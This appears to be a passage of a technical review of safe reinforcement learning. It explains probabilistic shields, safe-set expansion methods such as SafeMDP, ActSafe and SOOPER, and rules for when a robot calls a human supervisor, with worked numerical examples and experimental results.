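Pranger and Könighofer tested this in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds they built for shield experiments. In one world the agent had to reach a goal past lava, on tiles with a 10% chance of making it slip. Shielded agents with a limit of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another world an opponent patrolled the grid, and they used the worst-case form with a limit of zero. The shielded agent soon learned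 to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. They ran each setting five times.

### Ten tiles beside the lava

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot walks along ten tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in at each step, and can leave the path safely after any tile. If the limit $\delta$ is 10%, the shield permits the first step, because a robot that survives it could leave the path at once, which makes the step's risk exactly 10%. The shield permits the other nine steps for the same reason. The chance of surviving all ten is $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$, so the shield allows a walk with a 65% chance of ending in the lava.

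The formula gives the right risk for an agent that takes one risky action and then behaves as safely as possible. This agent takes another risky action instead, and the shield doesn't track the risks already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example in which a 10% risk at each step produces a total risk of 27.1%.

If the risk over the whole walk were limited to 10%, the robot could cross only one tile beside the lava, since two tiles bring the risk to 19%. It could walk all ten only if its chance of slipping were at most about 1.05% per tile.

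To enforce a limit on the whole run, a shield has to keep track of how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach a remaining risk allowance to the state and update it at each step. Suppose the limit for the walk is 20%. The first step kills the robot with probability 10%, so the allowance $v$ for a robot that survives must satisfy

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\,v\le 0.2$$

which gives at most about 11.1%. That is enough for a second tile, after which the allowance is about 1.2%. A third tile carries a risk of 10%, so the robot has to leave the path, or it can toss a weighted coin and go on about 12% of the time.

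### Safe agents that a shield has to block

Even a shield with a perfect memory of the present run cannot always determine whether an action keeps the agent within its safety limit, because the answer can depend on what the agent does in other runs. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model of five states. Suppose a lift takes the delivery robot to the east or the west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the limit is a 50% chance of a fall per run. An agent that uses only one of the shortcuts meets the limit, but an agent that uses both always falls.

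When the robot heads for the east shortcut, that run doesn't show what it would have done in the west wing. Blocking the shortcut interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but permitting both shortcuts lets through an agent that falls every time. Heck and colleagues show that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environment forces this choice. A designer who accepts some risk therefore can't have both the safety and the minimum interference of the worst-case form.

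Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. For their *optimistic* shield, they assume that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other wing. This shield never blocks an agent that meets the limit, but it permits both shortcuts. For their *pessimistic* shield, they assume the opposite. This shield keeps every agent within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield.

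Another compromise is to decide in advance which one of the shortcuts to permit. A program can do this gradually from records of the agent's behaviour, adding an action only if the worst combination of permitted actions still meets the limit. It blocks a new action the first time the agent tries it and may permit it from the next episode on. Adding actions during an episode would break the guarantee, because each run would add the shortcut on its own route, east or west, and an agent that would take either one would always fall. Shields built episode by episode permitted significantly more than the alternatives with the same guarantee, but they can need many records.

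### The human work that comes first

People have to do a good deal of work to set up a shield before training starts. They write the rule, build the model, set the risk limit and specify how the agent's observations correspond to the model's states. After that, nobody has to watch the agent, answer its questions or take over the controls, so the shield uses none of a supervision budget counted in queries or interventions.

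Pranger and Könighofer describe modelling as the main remaining burden. Their software reduces the programming to a few lines, but the designer still needs a model in a specialised language that many reinforcement learning researchers don't know. MiniGridSafe can write this model automatically because the program for a grid world already specifies everything that can happen in it, but nobody has such a program for a real office building. The software also lists every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small models.

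A safety model that leaves out the reward can be reused for many tasks and training runs, which may justify the work of building it. But nobody may notice an error in the model. If the modeller forgot that the floor can be wet, a person watching the robot might still see a puddle, but the shield would let the robot approach the stairwell at speed 3 until it was four squares away, when it needs six to stop on a wet floor.

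### What it takes to estimate one probability

If nobody knows the probabilities in the model, a program can estimate them from data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in statistics, gives a sufficient number of tries. After $n$ tries of an action, the observed share of slips differs from the true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the robot needs

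$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400$$

tries. If the action is a step beside the lava with a 10% chance of slipping, about 1,840 of them end in the lava. The robot would have to fall in nearly two thousand times to supply the data for a shield that prevents it from falling in.

The bound holds for any true probability, so it requires more tries than necessary when slips are fairly rare. A more exact calculation for a 10% slip rate gives about 3,500 tries, which still means about 350 falls. But a shield needs many such probabilities. To estimate 1,000 of them, with 95% confidence that all of them are within 0.01 of their true values, Hoeffding's bound requires about 53,000 tries of each.

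Ruling out an action takes far less data than approving one. Three falls in ten tries are enough to reject the claim that the risk is only 1%, but a robot would need 299 tries without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

### Shields from interval models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals rather than exact estimates. Their program samples each action in each state, computes an interval for every probability, and builds the shield assuming the most harmful probabilities within those intervals. The intervals are wide enough that there is at least a 95% chance they all contain the true values. If they do, every policy the shield permits meets the risk limit. More data makes the intervals narrower and the shield less strict.

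The method has two versions. In the first, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. In the second, the designer knows neither, and no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. The second version therefore requires the designer to know the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Once the transitions already seen account for so much of the probability that less than this minimum remains, no other transition is possible.

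The experiments used two variants of each of three environments: a video-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. The baselines were a shield built from the true probabilities and one that treated simple estimates as if they were exact. The number of samples ranged from 10 to 20,000 for each combination of state and action. The bomb grid has 225 squares and five actions, so 20,000 samples of each combination would total 22.5 million, which would take about 260 days at one sample per second.

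Both versions met the required level of safety in every environment where the program could build a shield. In slippery Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that the program could not build one. With more data, the rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities. The shield built from simple estimates often produced high rewards, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small and medium samples.

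However, most of the limits were lenient. Four of the six environments allowed a violation in up to half of all episodes, and the other two had limits of 5% and 1%. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so a single violation changed the measured rate by almost seven percentage points. The evidence that the 1% limit holds is therefore mainly the proof. The samples also came from a simulator that could start in any state and repeat any action. Collecting them with a real robot would have required placing it beside the lava 20,000 times.

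### Updating a shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does not use such a simulator. The agent starts each episode from the same state and collects data only by acting, so falls during data collection count as harm. A designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the program estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default.

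The shield permits an action if the agent could afterwards keep the risk of a violation within the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action meets this limit, the shield permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. Before the first update, almost every action looks too risky, so the shield relies mainly on this fallback.

Brorholt and colleagues compared the method with using no shield and with a shield that used the true probabilities. They repeated each setting 100 times in five small environments. In *aircraft*, a plane has to avoid another plane. In *antlion* and *gravity*, the agent may slip towards a predator or a gravity well. In *sinkholes*, the agent has to avoid holes, and in *crossroads*, it can take a safe road or a risky one. The table gives the reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes with a violation.

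| Environment | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | 400 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 78.71 / 5.4% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | −2.32 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

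In most environments, violations during training were about as frequent as with the shield that used the true probabilities. The agent without a shield was generally less safe, especially in *crossroads* and *gravity*, even though it received a penalty for every violation.

The 5% limit is not guaranteed over the whole episode. In *aircraft*, the final policies exceeded it at all three update intervals. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn, and the shield kept using the fallback. Frequent updates didn't help there either, and the violation rate was 12.9% with an update every 250 episodes.

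The number of steps over which the shield calculates risk also affects both safety and reward. In *crossroads*, each road is 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes ended in a violation. With 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and had no violations, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In *gravity*, extending the calculation from 6 steps to 200 cut violations from 47.1% to 1.5% but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

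### When a shield prevents learning

A shield that blocks all actions whose risk is uncertain can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show some of them to be safe. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues found that their method could get stuck this way.

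They responded by letting some exploration bypass the shield. In 5% of steps, the agent picks a random action from all actions, including the forbidden ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had allowed one route. This made no significant difference to the reward in some environments, but in *antlion* and *gravity* the agent missed better routes.

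The exception weakens the protection considerably, because an episode of 100 steps contains on average five unchecked actions. This may be acceptable if a violation dents a bumper, but not if it injures a person.

The shield can instead use the lower end of each interval, which in the example would permit the action at an estimated risk of 10%. The agent then explores more freely until experience shows an action to be dangerous. Cautious estimates did not always give safer policies. In *aircraft*, the agent first found a mediocre route, gathered a lot of data on it, and then had to stay on it because less familiar routes looked riskier. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, but this allows the most risk early on, before the agent has learned which actions are dangerous.

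*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies another way that blocking actions can interfere with learning. Standard proofs that an agent will find the best policy require it to keep trying every action in every state. If a supervising program always blocks an action in a given state, the agent never learns that action's value there and may settle for a worse policy.

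Chen proposes blocking actions according to how the agent reached the state. His example is a wheeled robot with a motor fault that makes two right turns in a row risky. A program could forbid a right turn only when the previous move was also a right turn. The robot could then still try a right turn in every place, as long as it sometimes arrived there by a different move. Some rules of this kind block too much. On a four-by-four grid, a rule that allows a move to the right only after two moves up would make that move impossible anywhere in the bottom two rows. Chen gives a test for whether the agent can still find the best policy under a rule, but the test requires a known environment without randomness.

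This helps when the danger lies in a sequence of actions, but a step into lava is fatal however the robot got there.

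## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

A cautious shield can stay too cautious because the agent never collects data on the actions the shield blocks. But if safety changes gradually from one action or place to the next, an agent can learn about an untried option from a similar one that it already knows to be safe. It measures how safe the familiar option is, calculates how much worse the neighbouring ones could be, and moves only to those that would be safe even in the worst case. Repeating this is called *safe-set expansion*.

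### A corridor with a wet floor

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and $f(x)$ is the grip of the floor at position $x$ minus the least grip the robot needs. A position is safe if $f(x)$ is at least the threshold $h=0$. The robot doesn't know $f$, but its designer knows that $f$ never changes by more than $L=2$ per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.) A measurement at $x$ then certifies every position $x'$ for which

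$$f(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h$$

At $x=0$ the robot measures 0.6. The grip can't fall to zero within a distance of $0.6/2=0.3$, so every position up to 0.3 is safe. The robot drives to 0.3 and measures 0.4, which certifies another $0.4/2=0.2$ and extends the safe region to 0.5. If the grip really falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 0.9, where a wet patch begins, the robot continues like this:

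| Measured at | Safety value | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Each move covers a third of the remaining distance to the wet patch, so the robot gets within 0.01 of it after 12 moves and never enters it. With a more cautious slope limit of 4, it would need 25 moves. A noisy sensor also slows the robot, because the robot has to use the lowest plausible value. If the reading of 0.4 could be off by 0.1, the robot certifies positions only up to 0.45.

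### What one answer can open up

Suppose the wet patch ends at 1.2 and the mail room is on the dry floor beyond it. The robot will never get there by this method, even with a perfect sensor, because a measurement at $x$ only shows that the floor is safe within a distance of $f(x)/L$. If $L$ is the maximum slope, this distance can't extend past the nearest unsafe point.

A supervisor who knows the building can help with a single answer. If they say that the safety value at 1.6 is at least 0.4, the robot can certify everything from 1.4 to 1.8 and continue measuring from there. If they say only that 1.6 is safe, the robot can certify just that position, since the value there could be barely above zero. It can then measure the value there itself and expand from that point. In both cases, the supervisor must also carry the robot across to 1.6 or show it another route.

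An answer about position 0.3 would be worth much less, because the robot can safely test that position itself. The marginal value of a query is therefore low inside the region the robot can explore alone and potentially very high beyond an unsafe gap, where one answer can open a whole region. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of situation, each answer covered only one kind. Asking about the far side of a gap is thus a good use of a small supervision budget. A wrong answer is also more dangerous there, because the robot has no nearby measurements that could contradict it.

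### Checking the way back

A robot can reach a safe place and still be unable to leave it. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compare this to skiing down into a valley that has no lift. They call an exploration policy safe if the agent, when recalled at a random moment, could return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability.

The agent must also know *how* to return. Suppose a robot considers two maps of a building equally likely. The way back is through the upper door on one map and the lower door on the other. Both maps have a way back, but if the wrong door leads to a trap, the robot has only a 50% chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible.

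Moldovan and Abbeel also show that states and actions can't always be sorted into safe and unsafe ones. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action, but one can return with a probability of 80% and the other always ends in a trap. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They therefore replace the safety condition with a stricter one that a program can check quickly. The stricter condition keeps the guarantee but can rule out some safe exploration.

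In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied a simpler problem, in which the learner chooses among settings and needs no way back because it can switch from any setting to any other between trials. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting with the highest value, and every value it samples must stay above a safety threshold. One of their applications was therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the value at every setting, with a margin of error, by assuming that similar settings have similar values. Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt converges to the best value reachable under the safety constraint.

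Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the two ideas. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state passes three tests:

- measurements elsewhere certify it as safe;
- the agent can reach it in one step from a state already in the set;
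- a route leads from it back to the set through certified states.

SafeMDP then looks for *expanders*, which are states in the safe set where a favourable measurement would certify new states as safe. It travels to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the set.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They define this region as the largest that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same start without visiting unsafe states, so it excludes a dry floor that can be reached only by crossing a wet patch.

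### A rover beside a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on real height maps of Mars. They chose this setting because a rover can't wait for instructions from Earth at every step. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm treated anything over 25 degrees as unsafe. The 120 by 70 metre area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave.

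SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without taking an unsafe action. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Without the check for steep slopes, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action, as did a rover that moved at random. A version with both checks that didn't look for expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

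However, the rover's margins of error were narrower than the theorem requires. For 525 measurements and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem's formula gives a margin of almost 500 standard deviations, even under generous assumptions. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4, which covers the true value about 84% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. They explain that guaranteeing safety over all steps together makes exploration very conservative, so they aimed for safety at each step instead. They also had to tune the model's settings to make exploration both safe and useful.

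### ActSafe expands a set of policies

A robot arm or a racing car has too many possible states to certify one by one. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) expands a set of safe policies instead. The learner starts with at least one policy that keeps the expected cost of an episode within the limit $d$. It builds a model of how the system moves and estimates the model's uncertainty about each state and action.

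ActSafe treats cost pessimistically. Let $P(\pi')$ be the expected cost of a policy $\pi'$ under the worst model that still fits the data. The algorithm may add a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where $D$ limits how much more the new policy could cost. This is the corridor rule with policies in place of positions. If the limit is 10 and the worst-case cost of a known policy is 6, the learner may add policies up to a distance of 4 away. When more data brings the worst-case cost down to 4, it may go up to 6 away.

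The learner explores optimistically by picking, from the safe set, the policy that it expects to visit the states and actions its model is most uncertain about. After a fixed number of these episodes, it stops exploring for its own sake and maximizes reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one in the region the learner could reach by expansion, though an unsafe gap can still keep the learner from reaching a better policy outside that region. The number of exploratory episodes needed could be large, because their bound on it grows at least 64-fold when the length of an episode doubles.

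In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten exploratory episodes. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur them, though it earned a higher reward afterwards.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. These networks have no useful knowledge at the start, so they gave every method 200,000 steps of practice in which safety violations didn't count. They compare this period to practice in a controlled or supervised setting. Supervising it would take a person about 56 hours at one step per second. After the practice period, ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than the other methods in Safety Gym, but earned slightly lower rewards than one of them.

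### SOOPER switches to a fallback policy

A *fallback policy* is a cautious policy known to be safe, to which control passes when the learner is in doubt. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use one in an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each step, the learner proposes an action $a_t$ in the current state $s_t$, and a program checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

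The first term is the cost incurred so far. $Q$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy, plus a margin for the model's uncertainty. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. If the total is below the limit $d$, the agent takes the learner's proposed action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 10 and has already incurred 6. Ignoring the discount, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and the program adds 2 for uncertainty. The total is 11, so the fallback takes over. In a later episode, more data has reduced the allowance for uncertainty to 0.5. The total in the same situation is then 9.5, so the robot can go ahead.

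The learner trains inside its own model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without harming anything. Each simulated run ends as soon as the check would hand control to the fallback, and the learner receives a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. It can therefore do better only by finding behaviour that beats the fallback without triggering the handover. It also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so it doesn't need a separate exploration phase like ActSafe's.

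### What the safety theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost within the limit in every episode. The proof relies on these assumptions:

1. The random disturbances at each step are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero.
2. The system's movements, rewards and costs change gradually, and the designer knows the maximum rates of change.
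3. The system's movements are regular enough for a Gaussian process to learn, and the designer knows a limit on their complexity.
4. The fallback policy meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, it also costs no more than the best safe policy would.
5. The model is *calibrated*, which means that the true behaviour of the system stays within the model's margins of error.

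An unlucky run can still exceed the limit, because the limit applies only to expected cost. Discounting also makes late harm count for little. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same collision at the start.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost during training, compared with the best safe policy overall and not just the best one reachable by expansion. This result depends on the fourth assumption. If the fallback never incurs a higher cost than the best policy from any state, the check will not interrupt the best policy once the uncertainty is gone. The designer has in effect supplied a safe way out of every state in advance, including those beyond a gap.

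### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The first experiments used five simulated tasks, including walking robots and navigation among hazards. Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policies in a simulator with altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then let SOOPER continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and its reward matched or beat that of any other method that stayed within the limit. The costs were averages over 128 runs, so they don't show how bad the worst runs were.

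SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted much less than a crash. In five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the fallback.

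A fallback that incorporates some knowledge of the task can also speed up learning. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared a fallback trained on the larger goal with one that simply braked. Both learners started from the policy trained on the larger goal. With the braking fallback, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

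### If the assumptions are wrong

The calibration assumption is hard to check in the neural-network versions of these methods. Both ActSafe and SOOPER measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake about a situation missing from that data, and then the robot gets no warning. In SOOPER's cart-pole task, giving more weight to uncertainty kept the agent within its safety limit more reliably but lowered its rewards. Someone has to choose this weight, and they can't safely do so by trial and error on a real robot.

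The smoothness assumption matters just as much. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot had assumed a maximum slope of 0.5, when the grip falls by 0.67 per unit. The first measurement would then certify every position up to $0.6/0.5=1.2$ as safe, and the robot could drive straight into the wet patch. In many of the experiments the cost isn't smooth. In Safety Gym it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, and in the race car experiment it jumps when the car touches a tyre. SOOPER worked anyway, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring something that changes gradually, such as the distance to the stairwell, instead of whether the robot has fallen.

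SOOPER kept average costs within the limit on all five tasks when the disturbances differed from the first assumption. Wendl and colleagues tested this by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. They attribute the result to sufficiently cautious fallback policies. Much of the safety therefore depends on work done before learning begins. For a second experiment with the race car, they trained a fallback policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, but a simulator-trained policy was already driving the car during the recordings.

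A fallback that is safe from the usual starting positions might not work in states that only an exploring agent would enter. Its training data may contain few such states, and a car heading for a tyre at full speed may be unable to stop whatever the fallback does. SOOPER's check reduces this danger by predicting the fallback's cost before each step, while there may still be room to brake. The check helps only if the model correctly predicts how the fallback will perform in unfamiliar states.

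The proof also requires the fallback to stay in control until the end of the episode. Each episode then ends with a reset, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

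## Rules for deciding when to ask for help

SOOPER hands control to a fallback policy whenever it predicts that the agent would exceed the safety limit. If no available policy is safe from every state, a person can serve as the fallback. The designer then needs a *gating rule*, a test that determines at each step whether the agent acts alone or a human takes part.

### Who decides

In *human-gated* methods, a person watches the agent and takes over when they see danger, while in *agent-gated* methods, a program calls the person. Many methods of both kinds build on DAgger. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DAgger collects an expert's labels on the states the learner reaches and retrains the learner on them. Labelling every state the learner reaches takes too much expert time, so in later methods the expert helps in only some states.

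Human gating produces useful training data. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) describes two human-gated methods, HACO and PVP, that give high values to the actions a person chose and low values to the agent's own. PVP uses +1 and −1 as the target values. A third method, RLIF, gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last action before each takeover. In all three methods, the takeovers replace a hand-written reward function.

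With agent gating, the person may not be watching, so safety depends on the signal that triggers the call.

### Four warning signals

*Novelty* can be measured as the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that such distances work poorly when an observation consists of many numbers. The next section covers a novelty-based rule with proofs.

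*Ensemble disagreement* requires several copies of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The signal is the variance of the actions they propose, which is often used as a stand-in for novelty.

*Predicted failure* is $1-\hat{Q}(s,a)$, where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, discounted so that later success counts for less.

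*Confidence width* is the difference between the highest and the lowest average reward that an action could have, given the data so far.

Each signal catches some dangers, misses others and sometimes causes a needless call.

| Signal | Danger it catches | Danger it misses | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A floor the robot has never visited | A spoon near someone's mouth in a well-practised feeding routine | New posters in a familiar corridor |
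| Ensemble disagreement | Copies that steer to opposite sides of an obstacle | A mistake that all copies share | Two equally good ways round a pillar |
| Predicted failure | A ring wedged against the peg it should slide over | A successful delivery that knocks someone over on the way | A harmless dead end |
| Confidence width | A drug with few recorded outcomes | A well-studied drug that helps 95% of patients and kills 5% | A little-tried drug that would be good even in the worst case |

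Two driving examples show disagreement failing as a signal for when to ask for help. Xue and colleagues plot a simulated car that is heading in a dangerous direction while its uncertainty stays low. In an example by Cai and colleagues, the agent doesn't ask for help when the car in front turns suddenly, but later asks for help on a curve it can handle safely. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

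### How ThriftyDAgger combines novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger calls for help if either of two signals is too high:

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta_h\quad\text{or}\quad\text{Risk}(s,a)>\beta_h$$

Hoque and colleagues define novelty as ensemble disagreement and risk as predicted failure. They use both because the risk estimate is reliable only in states similar to those in its training data.

1. The robot learns a first policy from human demonstrations, 30 of them in the ring-and-peg task.
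2. It runs this policy on its own to collect states.
3. From the target share $\alpha$ of steps with a call, a program sets each threshold so that the same share of the states visited so far lies above it.
4. During training, the robot calls a person whenever a state exceeds either threshold.
5. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the predicted risk is below the median of past states.

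The return condition is stricter than the calling condition, which makes takeovers longer but stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

The novelty test and the risk test both helped the robot thread the ring. It succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with both tests, and in 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either one. When a person was available to help after training, the full method succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 without the novelty test and 18 without the risk test. With only 20 attempts, the full method's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

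The method also worked on a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. The robot succeeded unaided in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 after human-gated training. People provided the help in these experiments, but success meant finishing the task, not avoiding harm.

### When danger is more common than the target rate assumes

A threshold set to meet a target call rate picks out the riskiest share of states, however risky they are. If the target is 1% of steps and the robot takes 10,000 steps, the risk test triggers about 100 calls for help. If 500 of the steps are dangerous and each call covers one of them, the robot goes through 400 dangerous steps alone, even if the risk estimates rank every state perfectly. If each of these steps carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 98%. If only 50 steps are dangerous,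 the robot could get help with all of them, but it would also make about 50 needless calls.

The real shortfall could be smaller, because one takeover can last through several dangerous steps and the novelty test adds calls. But neither effect ensures that calls increase as the danger does. If a building suddenly becomes more hazardous, the old thresholds at first produce more calls than planned. Once the program recomputes the thresholds from the riskier states, they rise and calls fall back towards the target, although the danger remains.

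To hold risk steady, a designer could have the robot call for help whenever its probability of failure exceeds a fixed threshold, and let the number of calls vary. This requires accurate probabilities, whereas ThriftyDAgger only needs to rank states correctly. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the target rate of calls at night, when fewer operators are available. Hazards such as stairwells are no safer at night, so the robot would also have to avoid more of the risky work.

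### Learning the rule from takeovers

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), developed by Cai and colleagues, trains a program to predict when an expert would take over. In states where the expert has acted, training pushes the score of the expert's action towards −1. It pushes the score of the agent's current action towards +1 if that action differs from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. A high score therefore means that the expert would probably step in. As the agent becomes more like the expert, fewer of its actions get high scores.

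Another part of the training passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this part, the success rate in simulated driving fell from 82% to 57%.

With AIM, the agent asks for help when its current score is in the top 5% of scores for past states. AIM therefore has the same weakness as ThriftyDAgger when danger is common, although its scores adapt to the agent's mistakes.

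In the driving experiment, a neural network trained for 20 million steps acted as the expert. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For human-gated methods, every step the expert watched counted towards this limit.

| Method | Gating | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Human | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Human | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
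| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM came close to the expert's success rate of 84%. It also did best in a four-room grid world, where it reached 63% success after 400 expert steps, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger after 2,000.

Counting watched steps is a fair way to measure effort when the supervisor is busy. But AIM needed almost five times as many expert driving steps as PVP, so it would look demanding if driving were much more tiring than watching. Its agent also drove about 5,800 steps by itself, mostly unwatched. The comparison of training effort counts steps, not crashes, so it is unclear how much harm the agent did in those steps.

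Cai and colleagues measured how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in safety-critical states, which they define as states where the expert brakes or turns sharply. AIM differed from the expert less often in these states than the other agent-gated methods did. However, the definition excludes states where the safe action is to keep still, however dangerous moving might be.

### Asking people whether the call was useful

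Xue and colleagues' method, agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), assumes that people make mistakes both when they watch and when they drive. It therefore uses judgements that people can make without time pressure. A separate gating program decides when to call the person for help. The person says whether the call was justified, takes control for a few steps, and then says whether this stretch went better than their previous one. The gating program learns to estimate the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and picks the option with the higher estimate.

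The learning agent receives −1 for the action before each call and 0 for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to a call. It doesn't imitate the person's driving.

A person can give this feedback when a call for help was needless, but not when the program misses a danger, because nobody is there to report it. The program then has only an indirect signal, from a model of the person's preferences. Xue and colleagues trained that model on stretches of human driving and found that it did not generalise accurately to the learning agent's own behaviour.

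The experiments tested the method in a driving simulator with college students who knew little about it, and added random delays to imitate remote control. Human involvement includes watching as well as driving. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Steps with human involvement | Safety cost in training | Success after training | Safety cost per test episode |
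|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.05 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.90 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.38 |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 0% | 1.92 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.78 |

The AGSA study provides the strongest evidence on safety among these studies because it used real people, counted their watching time and measured harm during training. AGSA had a lower safety cost than the two methods that required people to watch constantly, and needed people for only 40% of the steps. Its advantage over EnsembleDAgger in safety cost is about as large as the spread between the three repetitions, so it may be due to chance.

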